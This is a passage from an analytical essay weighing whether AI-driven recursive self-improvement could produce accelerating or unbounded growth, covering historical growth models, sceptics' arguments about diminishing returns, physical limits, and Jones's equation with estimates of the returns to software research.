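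Of twenty simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. When Roodman started from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but in the fitted model the chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes that the model has the right form, so it is almost useless for estimating the real chance that growth will stay moderate.

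Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt the model's hyperbolic form. When he fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and projected it forward, the actual size of the economy in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the projections. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of projections from the data before them, while the four since 1990 were all low. Random errors would not cluster like this. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, which is closer to Hanson's account than to a smooth hyperbola.

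The recent misses matter more for forecasting. Even with data up to 2019, the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, nearly twice the average of the previous two decades. The model bases its forecasts on the economy's size and does not account for its recent growth rate.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies the argument to technology itself. It holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the stages get shorter. In a 2001 essay, he traced a century of computing through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology eventually neared its limits, and another took over before progress stalled. Progress in computing could therefore keep accelerating even though no single technology could. But nothing guarantees that the next technology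 will arrive, as Solomonoff conceded about his own model.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at its final rate. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years.

An exponential curve has no special point that would date the singularity, so Kurzweil took his dates from thresholds. He expects that by 2029 machines will reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He chose 2045 for the singularity. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the combined power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s.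 A trillion dollars would then buy a billion times as much. These estimates cover only computing power and don't establish how much intelligence or scientific progress it would produce.

Kurzweil expected growth to be doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite, but thought that outcome implausible. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps the law of accelerating returns and his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He still expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud.

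Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to show that the acceleration is much older than computing. The gaps between his milestones shrink steadily. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected such milestones himself, objected that the result depends on what the author counts as a milestone. Anyone who lists "the first mammals" and "the personal computer" as single entries is already assuming that they are comparable.

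Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists, including ones from Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that they showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory. But the compilers all share a bias, because they know far more about recent events than about ancient ones. Someone compiling a list in 1700 would probably also have found that important events had recently become more frequent. Population and output are better evidence because they don't require anyone to judge how important different events were.

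### How far to trust the ancient record

However, nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC. Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on archaeology for the period before 200 BC and on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the period after it. The economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for all of his estimates before 1500 (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

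Estimates of ancient output are mostly derived from estimates of ancient population. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who inferred income from population growth using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. Roodman's series begins with the atlas's 4 million people, multiplied by a subsistence income. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman have therefore not confirmed the pattern independently. De Long himself warns, at Equitable Growth, that agreement between population estimates does not make them correct.

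Estimates of early population sometimes disagree. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main table gives 7 million people, while an older series by Edward Deevey, in Kremer's appendix, gives 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, population grew more than six times as fast in the four millennia before that date as in the four millennia after it, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to rise over time.

Kremer answers that random errors should hide the pattern he found. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next will look too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also found the same positive relationship in Deevey's data and in two other series. This is a fair defence of the overall trend, and no plausible error could make Stone Age growth as fast as that of the 1960s. But choosing between a smooth hyperbola and a few jumps, or deriving a date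 such as 2047, requires knowing what happened between those periods. In a discussion of the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one of the modellers conceded that the data are "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal debate.

### Could AI close the loop again?

The best evidence against continued acceleration comes from the last 150 years, the period with the best data. Davidson (2021) acknowledges in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate over that time. If anything, growth has slowed since the 1960s. A hyperbola fitted to ten thousand years of data does not explain either the steady growth or the slowdown.

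In Kremer's mechanism, more output once led to more people, and more people produced more ideas. Rich societies still turn ideas into output, but they no longer turn output into larger families. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that if ideas get harder to find, even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the break between output and population growth to about when von Foerster's paper appeared, and suggests that AI could repair the mechanism by turning money into researchers.

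Simple arithmetic from Roodman shows what a repaired loop would do. Suppose an economy begins with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. By the next generation it has invested enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds 4 units of each input instead of 1, raising each from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second because labour and technology both grow with the economy. If investment could not increase labour, the acceleration would be weaker or might not happen at all.

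If AI could fully replace human workers, spending money could increase the supply of labour. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* expects a slowdown but makes a similar exception for machine intelligence. It argues that, without machine intelligence, fertility would have to change radically for an economy to double much faster than every ten to twenty years. Computers do not have to be born and raised, so that limit would no longer apply.

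This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The case from history was supposed to require no assumptions about AI, and it now depends on AI being able to replace human researchers. History provides evidence that growth sped up for a very long time when output could increase the number of inventors, but it can't show whether machines will be good enough to replace those inventors.

The demographic explanation also has to account for the United States, where population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept growing at about the same pace. This doesn't refute Kremer, because Americans can use ideas from elsewhere and a growing share of people now work in research. But it does mean that a slowdown in births can take a long time to affect economic growth.

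A closed loop can also end in decline. In another simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources faster than sunlight could replenish them. The economy took off as before, but resources soon collapsed and output fell with them.

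## The case that progress will slow or level off

Sceptics about the singularity make two claims that are often confused. One is that each advance takes more effort than the last, so science has kept a steady pace only because the effort behind it has grown exponentially. The other is that all growth eventually reaches a limit. Either could be true without the other. Suppose equal amounts of effort bring improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Progress then gets steadily harder but has no limit, although a million improvements add up to only about 14. Bacteria in a dish, by contrast, have a limited food supply but can multiply at nearly full speed until it is almost gone.

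### Exponential effort, steady progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science advances at a roughly constant rate. Each discovery gives later researchers better tools, the number of scientists seems to have grown about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and computers had become a million times faster since 1960. But he judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He said that people who see exponential progress usually count papers or patents, which measure how many people work in a field rather than how far it has advanced.

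Chollet explained the pattern with a toy model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that progress within a field gets exponentially harder, and that exponentially growing effort only just makes up for this.

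His figures are much closer to a square-root law, in which N researchers together achieve √N times as much as one, than to an exponential decline. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, but the second achieves 39% of the first's and the third achieves 79% of the second's. Starting from 801, the square-root law predicts 332 and 255 for the next two. The law follows from the set-up, because if researchers always take the best value for effort first, their combined impact grows as the square root of their number until about two thirds of the field's total impact has been achieved. Under this law, if effort grows exponentially, so does progress, at half the rate, until the field begins to run out.

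Chollet also modelled an AI that researches AI and rewrites itself as it learns. He assumed that each discovery has a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before, so the total approaches a limit and progress dwindles to nothing. He conceded that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. The eventual stagnation follows from the assumed fixed fraction. If instead the square-root law holds and the AI works at a speed proportional to its accumulated impact, it advances at a constant speed until few discoveries are left in the field. This is because when its impact has doubled, it works twice as fast but each unit of effort brings half as much. The model therefore gives little support to Chollet's account of human science, but it does support his more important point that a self-improving system need not explode.

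Science also opens new fields, which add to the stock of discoveries. Chollet assumed that new fields appear according to the same law as discoveries within them, and he admitted that he had collected no data to test the model. His case therefore rests on the observation that progress has been steady. As evidence for this, he later cited surveys in which scientists rated past discoveries.

In the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet gave a more general reason, which he called "exponential friction". A device that kept increasing its own acceleration would never reach infinite speed, because air resistance would limit it, or in a vacuum something else would, perhaps the speed of light. In science, the friction is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger research communities spend more time communicating, and experiments cost more because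 researchers have already done the cheap ones. He calls this argument an intuition, not a proof. In an earlier essay, published in 2017 and summarised in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he also argued that human intelligence lies largely in our culture and tools, so our surroundings hold us back more than our brains do.

Some of the obstacles that slow research affect only people. Once an AI system has learned a field, its copies don't have to spend years learning it again. But an expensive experiment costs the same whether a person or an AI designs it.

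In the same interview, Chollet suggested that the effort put into science adjusts in a way that keeps progress steady. If investment falls, easy discoveries remain available until someone makes them. But if that is right, steady progress is partly a result of how much people choose to invest, and it is weak evidence of what a far greater effort would achieve. Even if steady progress requires exponentially growing effort, effort that grew faster than exponentially would speed it up. Millions of copied AI researchers could supply that effort, at least for a time.

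### Would machines run into the same friction?

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect progress to slow or level off. The first is that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, because it requires very fast growth through several orders of magnitude, and most growth doesn't last that long. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. It is fair to place this burden on anyone who predicts hyperbolic growth. Long exponential growth is less extraordinary, since transistor counts grew exponentially for fifty years. Thorstad therefore needs a separate argument, which he provides, that intelligence did not grow as fast as transistor counts.

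Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. Economists have measured falling research productivity in fields from drug development to chip design. Thorstad grants that machines handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, but he argues that this won't restore the supply of easy discoveries. Even a slight decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. A single slow step can also limit the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad also cites physical limits and the poor returns to computing power.

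In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. He argues that believers in the singularity confuse speed of thought with intelligence. In an example he adapts from Vinge, a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to forecasts that infer intelligence from computing power, as Kurzweil's do. It is weaker against the argument from copied researchers, which assumes machines that can already do research. A competent researcher who thinks ten times faster will finish sooner, except where the work has to wait for an experiment.

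Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, but people made all the improvements to deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners in general. The distinction is sound, but AI systems have since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code for new AI systems, as Ord notes. The dispute is now about how much such contributions matter.

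Walsh argues that, because of diminishing returns, a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a finite amount. This is true if each gain is half the last, as in his example, but gains that shrink as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit. His evidence, that AI projects have tended to make quick gains and then struggle, is consistent with either pattern. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that a "complexity brake" slows research on the mind because deeper understanding demands ever more specialised knowledge. In that case, the machines could improve quickly, but their subject would become harder even faster.

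Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the number of steps doubles with each added element, so doubling a computer's power lets it handle only one more element. Exponential growth in computing power then brings only linear growth in the size of problem a computer can solve. For other problems, the work grows faster than any exponential, and there are some that no computer can solve at all. Walsh admits that these results mostly concern worst cases and that AI uses methods that are usually good enough, though he thinks those methods have limits too. Human researchers have made progress despite facing the same hard problems, so the argument shows that intelligence has limits but not that any of them are near.

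### Chess, weather and the choice of scale

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the best numerical evidence for poor returns by comparing performance with computing power in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
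| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding (five systems) | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In every field, exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear gains. Chess shows why. If each player has ten possible moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to evaluate by ten, so looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. BP also faced clear friction as the easier sites ran out, with the success rate for a given amount of computing falling by 14 percentage points a year. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in hardware produces at best linear growth in anything resembling intelligence.

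The percentages in the last column probably overstate hardware's contribution, because software improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a finding that a modern chess program running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him.

Ord objects that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in the odds of winning. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, which means their odds of winning grew by 24% a year, doubling about every three years. Returns still diminish on this scale, because ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of winning by only about four.

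This defence is harder to make for weather forecasting. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Measured as the reciprocal of error, accuracy nearly doubled, growing by about 1.5% a year, while the forecasters' computing power grew by 48% a year. The scores for protein folding and drilling have a different defect, because they can't go above 100. The best protein-folding system in the data already scored 92, so the trend could continue for little more than one further tenfold increase in computing before reaching that limit. Gains on such a scale must eventually level off, even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

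Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. One such measure is the time horizon estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. But its growth doesn't settle much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. The time horizon was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. If each hour represented the same amount of ability, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, and on a logarithmic scale the advance looks much more ordinary.

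An example from Princeton CITP shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose designing machines is like chess, so that a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows over time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. But if "intelligence" here is a logarithmic score like Elo, the same machine's underlying strength grows roughly as T^T, which is faster than any exponential.

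Taking the logarithm of a quantity can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but a singularity is harder to remove. Ord points out that when a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two can't create or remove a finite-time singularity. Switching to a scale with a maximum can remove one. For example, if a system's success rate on a set of tasks reaches 100% on a certain day, the average time between its errors becomes infinite that day, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

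So the chess record can't show whether machine intelligence grows slowly or fast. For a self-improvement loop, it makes more sense to measure how long the next improvement takes, since everyone measures time on the same scale.

### S-curves and their ceilings

In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price argued that the growth of science as a whole must level off. By most measures of its size, science had doubled every ten to fifteen years for about three centuries, growing about 100,000-fold. Price reasoned that it couldn't grow another 100-fold, because there would then be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At one doubling every fifteen years, it would reach that size in a century. He inferred that the exponential growth must become logistic, and he suspected that science had already passed the midpoint of the logistic curve in the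 1940s or 1950s.

Price's arithmetic is sound, and the number of human scientists does have to stop growing exponentially. But his guess about the midpoint was badly wrong. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so science could at most have doubled in size after the point he guessed, and it is now many times larger. His ceiling was also a limit on people and money. It would not apply to research done by machines, and it doesn't determine how much each scientist discovers. Price also knew that a new curve can start where an old one flattens, as had happened with particle accelerators when better designs repeatedly replaced ones that had reached their limits.

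Theodore Modis, who had objected to Kurzweil's list of milestones, extended the argument to change in general. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen sets of milestones in the history of the universe. He preferred the logistic, which implied that change was already about as fast as it would ever be. A decade later, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argued that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He calculated that once growth visibly departs from the exponential, the quantity can grow only about tenfold more. He thought the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being and took this as one sign that the slowdown had begun, but that number has more than doubled since.

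Price and Modis were probably right that growth would slow in the curves they studied, but neither could tell when. The table shows why, using four curves that all start at 1 and initially grow 10% a year.

| Ceiling | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.70 | 7.08 | 17.3 | 61 | 99.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 7.36 | 19.8 | 130 | 957 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.1 | 148 | 21,550 |
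| None (exponential) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.1 | 148 | 22,026 |

After twenty years and a sevenfold rise, a curve with a ceiling of 100 is only 4% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 is less than half a per cent below it. By year 100, the first curve has levelled off at about 100, while the second has reached nearly 1,000.

A logistic curve falls below the original exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the percentage of the ceiling already reached. Someone whose data are accurate to within 10% therefore can't detect the ceiling until the curve is about a tenth of the way up. Growth rates don't help much, because growth that started at 10% a year has slowed only to 9% by then.

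This also explains Modis's factor of ten, which is correct for a curve that has visibly begun to bend. Before then, a good exponential fit suggests only that the ceiling is at least ten times the present level. It could be a million times the present level, so locating it requires evidence other than the curve.

### How far away the limits are

Physics limits how little energy conventional computers can use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum. But each operation involves many bits. If it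 has to erase a thousand of them, efficiency could improve about 250,000-fold, or eighteen doublings, before reaching the limit. Newer chips are several times more efficient than the H100, which accounts for two or three of those doublings. Landauer's limit applies only to computations that erase information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle go below the limit.

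Other limits are much further away. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that no system could process more than about 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and only if it turned its entire mass into energy and used all of it for computing. The H100 is about 36 powers of ten short of Lloyd's limit. At one doubling every two years, reaching it would take about 240 years, but no one knows how to build such a machine.

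Practical limits are likely to matter long before that. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Ord lists several more ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might stall:

- **Chips.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
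- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same computer.
- **Data.** The available training data leave out a great deal, especially skills and background knowledge that people don't put into words.
- **The starting point.** The first system may have weaknesses that stop it from improving far enough to meet any of the other limits.

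A new kind of chip or algorithm could raise the first two ceilings, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes. The data ceiling may be harder to raise. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough on problems without such a check. AI might then become much more efficient but remain worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

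There may also be a ceiling on intelligence itself. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, since at some point the ball is round enough. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, his bound limits only how well a mind uses what it has, not how much computing power it gets or how many copies of it are at work. Ord accepts that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game when the odds were heavily against it, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are either close to whatever limits exist or far below them.

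### What remains of "unbounded"

Defenders of the singularity can accept all of these ceilings because, as Ord replies, a distant ceiling still allows a long acceleration first. For instance, Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario requires software to become about 500 times better. If the ceiling on software quality were 10,000 times the present level, the rule for logistic curves implies that it would slow growth by only about 5% at the end of the 17 months. The scenario could still fail for other reasons.

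Sceptics can answer that even if the limit on hardware is remote, the limit on ability may be fairly near. Chess programs went from novice level to far beyond the human champion while the computing power they used grew by eight powers of ten. If the returns to computing stay logarithmic, the 36 powers of ten between the H100 and Lloyd's limit would bring only four or five times as much improvement in Elo points as chess programs have already made. The limit looks much further away when measured by the odds of winning, since four times as many Elo points means an astronomical increase in those odds.

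Progress that needs matter and energy can't be literally unbounded. Even a civilisation that spread through space could reach only a finite region, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. People can still argue that the physical limits are so many doublings away that a forecast for the next few decades can ignore them. Even if they are that remote, growth towards them could be exponential or very slow. Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion could also level off far below the physical limits, at a point that depends on the hardware, data and algorithms available.

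## How strong the feedback must be

AI research can keep speeding itself up only if the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that reduces this comparison to two numbers, and researchers have since tried to estimate their ratio for software.

### Jones's equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, and that doubling their number would double the rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, since they had hired far more researchers without growing faster. In his version, technology improves at the rate

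dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are.

Lambda (λ) measures duplicated effort. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers work on the same ideas and all have to coordinate, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

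Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate, as in the older models. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology has doubled, and if β is 2, they achieve a quarter.

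Any β above 0 rules out lasting exponential growth with a fixed number of researchers. Suppose β is 1 and a fixed staff improves technology by 10% in the first year. The staff then adds that same amount every year, so the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but technology still eventually passes any fixed level. If β is below 1, progress also keeps accelerating in absolute terms, because the staff adds more each year than the year before.

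The growth rate stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, for example, cumulative research effort has to quadruple for technology to double.

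### When AI systems are the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number of researchers is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs them and A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how many AI researchers each unit of computing power can run. (Solomonoff's model had the same loop, with cheaper chips in place of better software.)

Replacing L with C × A gives

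growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent λ − β. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

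Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. When λ is 1, an r of 1.5 as defined here corresponds to 1.33 in his notation.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with machines that write research papers. At first, one machine writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two machines. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 5 weeks, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but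 progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

The table applies Jones's equation to three values of r. It assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.79 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Second doubling (months) | 9.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Fourth doubling (months) | 6 | 12 | 29.3 |
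| Seventh doubling (months) | 3 | 12 | 71 |
| Tenth doubling (months) | 1.5 | 12 | 174 |
| First ten doublings together (months) | 52 | 120 | 642 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 1.5 this takes a little over four years, and infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next six months, so the formula reaches infinity after about 58 months. At r = 0.7 the same thousandfold improvement takes more than 53 years. AI researchers still help at r = 0.7, because each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, compared with 2.7 times for a fixed human staff.

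An r just above 1 produces only a mild speed-up. At r = 1.1, the formula takes more than 16 years to reach infinity. The timing also depends on λ. With r at 1.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 means that each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 110 months instead of 58. So an estimate of r alone can show whether the loop speeds up, but not how soon it would produce dramatic change.

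Progress that eventually fizzles can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software efficiency is doubling every month by the time AI takes over all the research. If r is 0.7, the next five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months. They think this is roughly as fast as leading AI systems improve now with the help of better chips and bigger budgets.

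All of these cases hold r constant and assume that more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that if more researchers cannot make up for this shortage, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

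### Estimates of r for software

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, it can be estimated while humans are still doing the research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this method to the whole United States economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. A more complex statistical fit gives 0.25, which means doubling the research effort raises productivity by only about a fifth.

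Software seems to do much better. Erdil and colleagues compared efficiency gains with research effort in four areas, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

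They also studied Stockfish, a chess program that its developers have improved continually since 2013. They converted its gains in Elo rating into reductions in the computing power needed, counting every 99 points as a halving. The resulting r is about 0.8.

Only the logical solvers have a range entirely above 1, and Eth and Davidson consider them less relevant to advanced AI than computer vision. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last at the low end of the range for vision, and a third less time at the high end. The data are therefore consistent with both a fizzle and a rapid explosion.

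Eth and Davidson adjust these figures by judgement. They think r might be up to twice as high after allowing for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as adapting an AI system after its main training or giving it better tools. It might double again because AI systems also learn to do new things, which measures of efficiency don't capture. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because in an explosion driven by software alone, researchers would not have the growing supply of computing power they had in the past. Some past discoveries may also have been easy only because bigger computers made new kinds of algorithm practical to try.

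These adjustments are reasonable, but each is large enough to move r across the threshold, and little data supports any of them. Vision researchers also mostly measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

Later estimates have not settled the matter. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that allows for tasks AI can't yet do. It estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and finds an explosion in 49% of simulated cases.

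More data of the same kind may not narrow these ranges much, because nobody is sure which researchers to count. For a chess program, the count could include only the few people developing the best programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If the number of leading developers also doubles every year, r is 1 by that count. If the wider field takes two years to double, r is 2 by the broader count. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base.

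It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately from the American data. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 66 annual observations are only about as useful as three. The ratio between λ and β is easier to estimate, but only if research effort has an effect at all, and Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised American productivity must have other reasons. Most people have such reasons, since new technology has to come from somewhere, but the exact value of r then depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

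Even a perfect estimate of r today would not settle what happens later, because r will fall as software approaches its limits. The value that matters is the one when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner this happens, the more room for improvement will be left and the more likely an explosion becomes.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Jones's equation with AI researchers, growth that outpaces every exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date, because the growth rate is proportional to a power of A. By Moravec's rule, any positive power is enough, however small. Ord shows that other equations don't have this property.

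His test is to add up the times that successive gains take. If the total is finite, there is a singularity, as when r is 1.5 and the total is 58 months. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew. The growth rate then rises by the same amount with every doubling of A, so the doublings take about 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and the hundredth takes about 4 days. The sum of these times grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, so technology is finite on every date.

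This second, logarithmic process is faster for the first eleven doublings. With r at 1.5, the first five doublings take 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 and 4.8 months, and doublings don't become shorter than the logarithmic ones until the twelfth. By then technology has grown more than two-thousandfold. An observer who watched both processes up to that point would probably guess wrong about which one would reach infinity in a finite time.

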